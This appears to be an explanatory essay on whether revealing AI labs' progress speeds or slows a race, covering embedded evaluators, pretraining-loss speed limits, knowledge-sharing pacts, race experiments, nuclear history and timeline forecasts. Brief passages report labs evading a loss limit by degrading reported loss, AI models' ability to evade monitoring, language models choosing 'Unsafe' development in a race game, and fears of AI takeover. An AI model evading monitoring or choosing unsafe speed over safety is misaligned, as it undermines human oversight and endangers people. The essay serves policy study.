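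A METR team has already started working in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. The company also notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

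This arrangement keeps a lab's methods from its rivals, but the rivals have to trust the evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic can also require redactions, as it did with METR's October assessment. An organisation with staff inside several labs would also know who was ahead, so each lab would need to be confident that this information wouldn't leak.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do the job, partly because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These problems also weaken the comparison with banks, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

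A law could fix the problem of revocable access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Staffing may also improve, because Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. A lab's rivals would have little reason to rely on evaluators that lab chose and paid.

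### A speed limit based on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that such evaluators measure pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), the loss on that token is −ln p, and the lab averages this over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. Its perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options.

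In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI systems get most of their intelligence from this kind of prediction, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. Developers would agree on a level of loss and promise not to go below it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

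OpenAI published its own figures to start the process, and Pachocki conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". From those figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Rivals that had assumed the old pace now know that OpenAI is moving faster.

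Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but nobody can tell from the two curves which company is ahead. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, and Anthropic uses different data. Anthropic also splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, the first reports a loss of 0.92 per token and the second 0.71. Only the shapes of the companies' curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

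This helps with an agreement to slow down, because rivals can see from a lab's flattening curve that it has slowed, without learning its rank. Each lab could promise to go no faster than its own past average, which for OpenAI might mean 0.022 a year. But that would favour the labs that had been moving fastest, and it would not create the common ceiling that Pachocki wants, which requires all labs to use the same test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily supply one. If that party kept the scores private and published only whether each lab was above the ceiling, rivals would learn little more than they need to verify the agreement.

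Kaplan welcomed shared measures but had three objections to relying on loss. One was that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

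Kaplan also thinks labs could evade the limit very easily, by training models in a way that worsens the reported loss but leaves them just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Outsiders can check the limit with a single number, but to catch subtler tricks, auditors would need to see the lab's methods. They would have to read its training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

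The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related point from the exchange, that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. Larsen and colleagues also worry about this, because unused discoveries could leak to other developers or let a lab that broke the agreement get far ahead before its rivals could respond.

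Larsen and colleagues would still support the limit, since a delay is useful even if some of the lost progress returns later. They would prefer to restrict improvements in training methods too. Kaplan would also measure finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would close the gap that o3 exposed, but a public capability score is the most direct evidence of who is ahead. Labs would risk less by reporting such scores to evaluators than by publishing them.

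### Making all the research public

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, two of the three researchers who analysed the loss limit, also helped write a proposal that calls for far more openness. AI 2040's *Plan A* is both a scenario and a policy recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Governments can enforce safety rules because they can see what everyone is doing.

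Plan A avoids the trade-off by giving up the secrets that inspections might expose. No lab needs to hide its methods or its rank if everyone has the same methods and nobody is far ahead. The leaders would lose their advantage at the start, so they would have to value an end to the race more than their lead. The plan also depends heavily on enforcement. In the models of safety precautions, races are often most dangerous when many competitors are level with each other, and Plan A would create that situation. The plan allows for a further deterrent, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement collapsed anyway, many more developers would be able to race than before it began.

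### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

A leader could also share only some of its knowledge, in return for a promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states racing to develop transformative AI. Research may lead to a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might end the race.

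Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good and they compete again. The leader knows it will finish first, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

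In the paper's main numerical example, losing the race costs four times as much in each later period as winning it brings. The pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind:

- At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share its discoveries.

In the example, if losing is only as bad as winning is good, the pact fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard, because the leader would rather race than share. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of pact easier. Under other assumptions, the pact works for a wider range of gaps. When ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact.

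Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. With payments, the gap keeps widening until the leader no longer fears the laggard and stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

Stafford and Trager also found that the pact can survive without perfect monitoring. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still decide against secret research because it is too expensive or because an accident would expose it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over at fixed intervals. A fixed schedule hides how fast the leader is advancing, which a transfer after every discovery would reveal. However, a leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing left to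 share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

The model for the pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager argue that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this bargain because several states were close to being able to build a bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could make them. Alliances probably account for part of that restraint. Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

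Unlike a yes-or-no limit, this kind of pact requires both sides to know fairly accurately how big the gap is. In the main example, if the laggard is two discoveries behind but thinks it is only one behind, publishing the true gap could make a pact possible. But if both sides think the gap is two and an evaluator finds that it is three, publishing the result would give the leader a reason to stop sharing.

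## Test the predictions against experiments and past races

Like most of the predictions so far, Stafford and Trager's pact depends on how rivals react when they learn who is ahead. Researchers have studied this in experiments where volunteers race each other for small sums. The nuclear arms race and the release of a Chinese AI model in 2025 show how governments and firms reacted when much more was at stake.

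### An AI race with a choice between Safe and Unsafe

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of online volunteers play rival technology companies. 340 people finished the game. Each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points than Safe, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

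The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows what each player could expect from a nine-round race under these rules. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

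| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against an always-Safe rival | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At a maximum of 10%, two players who both race lose nothing by it, so only the 60% and 90% groups faced a dilemma. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the researchers added it after seeing the first results, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

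The opponent's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Restraint in the repeated Careful/Rush game depends on this kind of response.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each person's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again, perhaps because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses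 in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The rules also gave laggards a reason to gamble. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. In real races, laggards can also have accidents, and those accidents can hurt other people.

Every participant could see both players' previous choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The experiment varied only the maximum risk, and positions arose from the players' own choices. It therefore shows how people behaved when they could see they were behind, but not whether they would have acted more safely if they hadn't known.

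### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human participants. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but for different reasons. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people's choices barely differed between the two.

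The models' choices also depended heavily on the role the researchers gave them. Telling a model that it was a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate comprehension test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A forecaster could use language models to simulate how labs would react to a piece of news, but the answer might depend mostly on which model and instructions the forecaster picked.

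### Contests with the score hidden or shown

Other experiments did vary what rivals knew, but their contests involved no danger. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, paired up 96 students for contests of ten periods. In each period a student could pay $1 to draw a random score, and the highest score at the end won $10. Pairs averaged 8.5 draws per contest when students saw only their own scores, and 7.5 when the leading score was displayed. Theory predicted a larger drop, from 8.4 to 6.3. The actual drop was smaller partly because followers kept drawing for longer than predicted. When the leading score was already above 15 in the second period, followers drew again 56% of the time, compared with a predicted 8%.

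Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026), in *Procuring New Ideas*, varied what 324 students learned about their rival after the first of two stages: nothing, only who was ahead, or the actual scores. Their theory predicted that more information would encourage investment when the prize was small relative to the cost, and discourage it when the prize was large. With the smallest prize, students who saw the scores did invest more often than those who saw only the ranking, by about 7 percentage points. With larger prizes they found no clear difference, so the predicted discouragement did not appear.

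Students who saw the scores also invested more when the two were close. They had no reason to in this contest, because each new draw was independent of earlier ones and only the score they had to beat mattered. If people respond to a close race for its own sake, news that two labs are level could raise effort more than models of rational rivals predict.

Visible scores can also raise effort outside the laboratory. Bossard and colleagues cite an estimate by Lemus and Marshall that Kaggle, a website that hosts data-prediction contests, would receive 21% fewer entries without its public leaderboard. Hudja and colleagues calculate that a leaderboard would raise effort in their contest too if the contest lasted long enough, because followers would have more time to catch up.

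Experiments on races with a finish line mostly show that rivals try hardest when they are level. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players with equal progress invested the most and followers the least, with leaders in between. Players also invested more when the finish was close. Zizzo (2002), who tested the multistage race of Harris and Vickers, likewise found that level rivals invested more near the end. But Zizzo's leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and as the gap widened, followers did not drop out in the way the theory predicted. One possible reason is that progress depended partly on luck in Zizzo's race but not in Kassab and Xie's.

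Followers held back in Kassab and Xie's race, where catching up cost money that they would probably lose. Followers took more risks in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, where the faster option paid better and endangered only winners. A lab that falls behind could do both, spending less and testing less.

None of these experiments both let players give up safety for speed and varied what players knew about each other. The results therefore can't show whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues often found, or less dangerous, as Emery-Xu and colleagues usually found.

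### The atomic bomb

Historical cases involve real dangers and real governments, but each race happened only once. Even when documents show that officials reacted to a piece of news, they seldom show what those officials would have done without it.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw at once that it might make a bomb possible. According to the historian Spencer Weart, only Szilard had concentrated on the problems of nuclear energy and secrecy for the previous five years. In 1936 he had assigned a patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it from Germany.

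On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss uranium fission privately, and publish nothing if it turned out to release neutrons, which could split further atoms. Leading American and British physicists agreed to keep quiet, but the pact depended on everyone's restraint, and it fell apart when Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's wartime history, reproduced by Atomic Archive, suggests he refused because the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had printed a letter on the subject. The letter was apparently innocent, since its author had sent it in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

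Joliot's group published its count of the neutrons in April 1939. Within days, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen had written to German officials about the possible uses of a chain reaction. The history of the bomb has few more direct links between a publication and a government's response. But German physicists already knew about fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves, so withholding the count might have delayed them by only a few months.

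Fear of a German bomb also started the American project. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) recounts that Szilard drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to act. When progress was slow, Szilard used publication as a threat. He wrote a paper on how to set off a chain reaction and asked the journal to hold it back. In March 1940, Einstein told Roosevelt in a second letter that the paper would appear unless somebody stopped it. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* describes this episode.

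In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published, and papers on fission soon stopped appearing. That year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by anything. The result was important, but according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, the paper went almost unnoticed. Flyorov saw that nobody in the West had responded and that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that this silence meant the Americans must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should build one first.

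Stalin approved a small project later that year. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941, so nobody can say how much difference Flyorov's letter made. But the letter does show that a rival can draw the right conclusion from missing papers, and a lab that suddenly stops publishing should expect this.

Secrecy may still have slowed Germany down. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was less pure than he thought and got a discouraging result. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, since cost and a lack of official interest also held the project back.

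Germany, the rival the Americans feared, was hardly racing to build an atomic bomb. By mid-1942 the German authorities had decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war, and they kept the work small. British intelligence concluded in early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb project. In November 1944 the American Alsos mission found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed this.

Work in the United States continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944, was the only scientist to quit the project because Germany had no bomb. By then the government had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, the advantage a bomb might bring over the Soviet Union, and the nearly $2 billion it was spending. Szilard, whose fear of Germany had helped start the project, petitioned against using the bomb on Japan in July 1945. Correcting the mistaken belief that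 had helped start the race did not stop it. However, few people at Los Alamos heard about the Strasbourg papers at the time, so the case can't show what would have happened if everyone had.

Secrecy at least left open the choice to publish later, whereas the army could not have withdrawn results that Germany had already read. APS News (2024) describes a statement that reached the *Physical Review* in April 1946, in which the army sought to release useful scientific information it had withheld during the war.

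### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of how many such missiles the Soviets were deploying, so they estimated how many the Soviets could build. In 1958 they projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 within two or three years of fielding its first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

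American politicians, including John F. Kennedy in the 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap". The United States sped up its own missile programmes and stationed shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap, because U-2 spy planes had found few signs of Soviet deployment. But the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower could not cite the pictures in public without exposing the flights. The public therefore debated the gap with worse information than the president had.

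From August 1960, the Corona spy satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the planes had. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The true number was about four, and the missile gap was in America's favour.

The satellites settled the argument about who was ahead, but the build-up continued. Kennedy had already expanded the missile programmes in early 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had wanted many more, so the new evidence may have helped to limit the total, but nobody knows by how much. As with the bomb, the evidence came after the original fear had led to budgets, factories and political promises that no longer depended on it.

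In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. This reassured Americans, but Khrushchev also learned from it that his bluff had failed. The next year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. Historians usually list offsetting American superiority among his motives, along with protecting Cuba from invasion. If they are right, clear evidence of a wide gap led the laggard to gamble, as it can in Stafford and colleagues' model. Simpler race models predict that the laggard would ease off.

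### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. It worked through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the best models of its kind. Rivals learned from the release that a Chinese lab was closer behind than many had assumed, despite American limits on chip exports. They also learned roughly how DeepSeek had built R1, because the company published its method.

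Many people also came to believe something false. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. News reports often treated this as the whole cost of matching the leading labs, although DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The cost figure had already been public for a month, but by late January everybody was talking about it, and investors knew that other investors were too.

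Firms and governments responded within days. Sam Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Dario Amodei argued that it made export controls on chips more important. In April the US government restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia banned it from government devices. The Italian and Australian measures concerned privacy and security and had little to do with the pace of the race.

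Few of the bigger decisions of those weeks can be confidently traced to R1. One day after its release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, but they had been preparing it for months. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, roughly on the schedule Altman had given before R1 came out. Officials had also been discussing tighter limits on the H20 before R1. Meta and Microsoft kept the spending plans they had announced earlier in the month, even though cheaper training could have been a reason to cut them.

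There is even less evidence about safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, down from months in the past, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. That competition came from several American rivals as well as DeepSeek, and had been growing since well before January. Altman's remark is good evidence that a rival's success made OpenAI want to move faster, but nobody outside the company has been able to show whether it also led OpenAI to take less care.

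## Weigh the arguments over publishing AI timeline forecasts

Unlike R1, a working model that rivals could download and test, a timeline forecast is only an argument about the future. But forecasts can also influence investors and governments, so some people worry about how predictions of short timelines affect the race.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways in which true information can do harm by spreading. One is by drawing attention to something already public, as happened with DeepSeek's cost figure. A forecast that only collects known evidence could do the same. Another is by undermining cooperation between rivals who cooperate because they expect to meet again. If they know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. No forecast is exact enough to identify the last generation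 of models before AGI, but a narrower forecast leaves labs less uncertain about which generation that will be.

Bostrom also pointed out that good behaviour often depends on what people expect of each other. Honest people, for example, prosper where most others are honest but lose out where most are corrupt. Even true information can leave everyone worse off if it changes these expectations.

### How a forecast could fulfil itself

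The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024. According to Lawfare, it argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, and that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage to whichever of the United States or China got there first. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes predictions that big technology companies would each invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and that superintelligence would become America's "most important national defense project".

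Critics thought Aschenbrenner's essay could help create the race it described. *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the essay's account of AI as a contest for national security makes a dangerous world more likely. In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, Hanania recalls the political scientist John Mearsheimer telling Chinese audiences that conflict with the United States was practically inevitable. Hanania writes that if they believed this, the theory became more likely to prove correct.

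This criticism is mainly about rivalry rather than dates. In the version of the Careful/Rush game where a lone rusher's payoff is only 3, two labs that know the prize is near can either both take care or both rush, and each will rush if it expects the other to. A widely believed claim that the other side is racing can therefore be self-fulfilling without bringing AI any closer.

A forecast could also bring AI closer by attracting investment. Suppose AI would arrive in 10 years if nobody published a forecast, and each year by which a published forecast falls short of 10 draws in enough money to bring AI forward by x years. A forecast of T years then leads to AI in

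10 − x(10 − T) years

If x is 0.5, a forecast that AI will arrive in 6 years makes it arrive in 8 years instead of 10. The forecast would come true only if x were 1. A missed date therefore doesn't prove that a forecast had no effect.

Showing that a real forecast had such an effect is much harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. But the order of events does not show that the essay caused the recommendation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that technology executives had promoted the idea of a race with China for years. One of them, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America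 must win "the AI War".

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked the essay's predictions and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. For example, the United States loosened export controls, when Aschenbrenner had expected tighter security. This counts against the idea that the essay could make policy follow its predictions. Its success on computing is ambiguous evidence of influence, because spending was already rising quickly when the essay appeared.

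Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. Hirshleifer pointed out that people who have already bet on an answer gain by publicising it. This incentive is a reason to check a forecaster's argument carefully, but it is not evidence that the argument is wrong.

### Why forecasters publish anyway

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the arrival of superhuman AI month by month, with one ending where developers race and another where they slow down. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending the scenario. They hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. They also thought that concrete predictions would expose questions that vague ones hide, and let people judge years later who had been right. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said on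 AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that there were no good scenarios that played events all the way through.

A vivid warning can also prevent what it describes. Scene Wiki's *AI 2027* repeats a hope that researchers considering "neuralese", in which an AI reasons in a form that people can't read, will remember that choosing it doomed humanity in the scenario. If they decide against it for that reason, the forecast will have been useful even though this part of it didn't come true.

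The most practical argument for publishing is that safety research and legislation take time. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) suggests that openness about capabilities and expected progress would help people invest in controlling AI when that work is most needed. The paper also cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that such openness can worsen a race, and calls the overall effect mixed. It makes a stronger case against sharing algorithms and code, which would narrow the gap between competitors and leave the leader less room to pause. A forecast can provide some of the benefits of openness without revealing technical methods.

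The case for giving warning is strongest when governments would not otherwise prepare. Add a government to the original Careful/Rush game, and suppose that preparing lowers its payoff by 2 but prevents a loss of 10 if the prize is near. If everyone puts the chance that the prize is near at 15%, the government expects to lose 1.5 by doing nothing, so it does not prepare. A reliable public forecast would let it prepare only when necessary and save it 1.2 on average, while the two labs together would lose 0.9. If everyone put the chance at 50%, the government would prepare even without the forecast. The forecast would then save it only 1 on average, by sparing it needless preparation, while the labs would lose 3.

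The labs lose nothing in this example if they already know what the forecast contains. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic also has the evidence it removed from METR's published assessment. It can therefore judge its own pace better than any outsider can. An outside forecast mainly helps people without this access, including governments that might regulate the labs, but also investors and foreign states that might join the race.

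Keeping forecasts secret would widen this gap. Bostrom's 2011 paper quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets get much of their power from that access. Outsiders therefore have reason to be sceptical when insiders say that publication is dangerous. Bostrom added that clumsy suppression can alert a rival to an idea's value, as the missing American papers on fission alerted Flyorov. Making exceptions to truthful reporting when it is convenient might also weaken the habit of telling the truth.

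Finally, a reliable forecast can help if rivals already believe something worse than the truth, as it does in the Careful/Rush game once both labs are rushing. But a more accurate forecast would not correct every exaggerated belief. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans describe the race as under way. Evidence about what China is doing would correct that belief more directly than a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

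### The update of November 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and others now work at the AI Futures Project, which regularly revises its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. The biggest reason was an assessment METR had published five days before, which estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, a level the scenario in *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Less than three months before the update, the probability of that much AI-driven acceleration by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

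The main forecast concerns a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. Now all the authors expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their methods for dating the SAR gave a range of answers:

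| Method | Predicted date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit to research from each gain in AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
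| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods start from data about one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and warned that China could probably steal the method for training an SAR, and perhaps the model itself. A government could take this warning as a reason to improve security, to negotiate or to hurry.

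Others drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until security and control had improved. Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to AI that excels at everything might require data from other fields, which the research AI could not quickly collect.

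On 30 November, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws to slow it. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and argues for pausing as soon as possible. Amodei had set out a plan for pacing in September, two months before the new forecast, so the forecast cannot explain that position.

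Lifland's reply also shows that a forecasting model, unlike a bare date, can be used to compare how much different delays would slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that if labs had to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research, an SAR would arrive about two months later. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. People who distrust the model's dates may still find these comparisons useful.

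None of these responses called for faster development, but that is weak evidence about what labs or governments did. People who want a pause have to persuade others in public, whereas a lab can speed up without announcing it.

The forecast reached audiences beyond AI safety researchers. Within two days, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) explained it to Chinese readers, and the following week the American publication Defense One ran Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) under a headline about superintelligence arriving as soon as next year. The two articles show that a forecaster cannot choose which country's officials will read a public forecast, though neither shows that a government changed its plans.

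### Date, precision and danger

A forecast contains at least a date and some degree of confidence in it, and often a message about danger. Each can affect the race differently.

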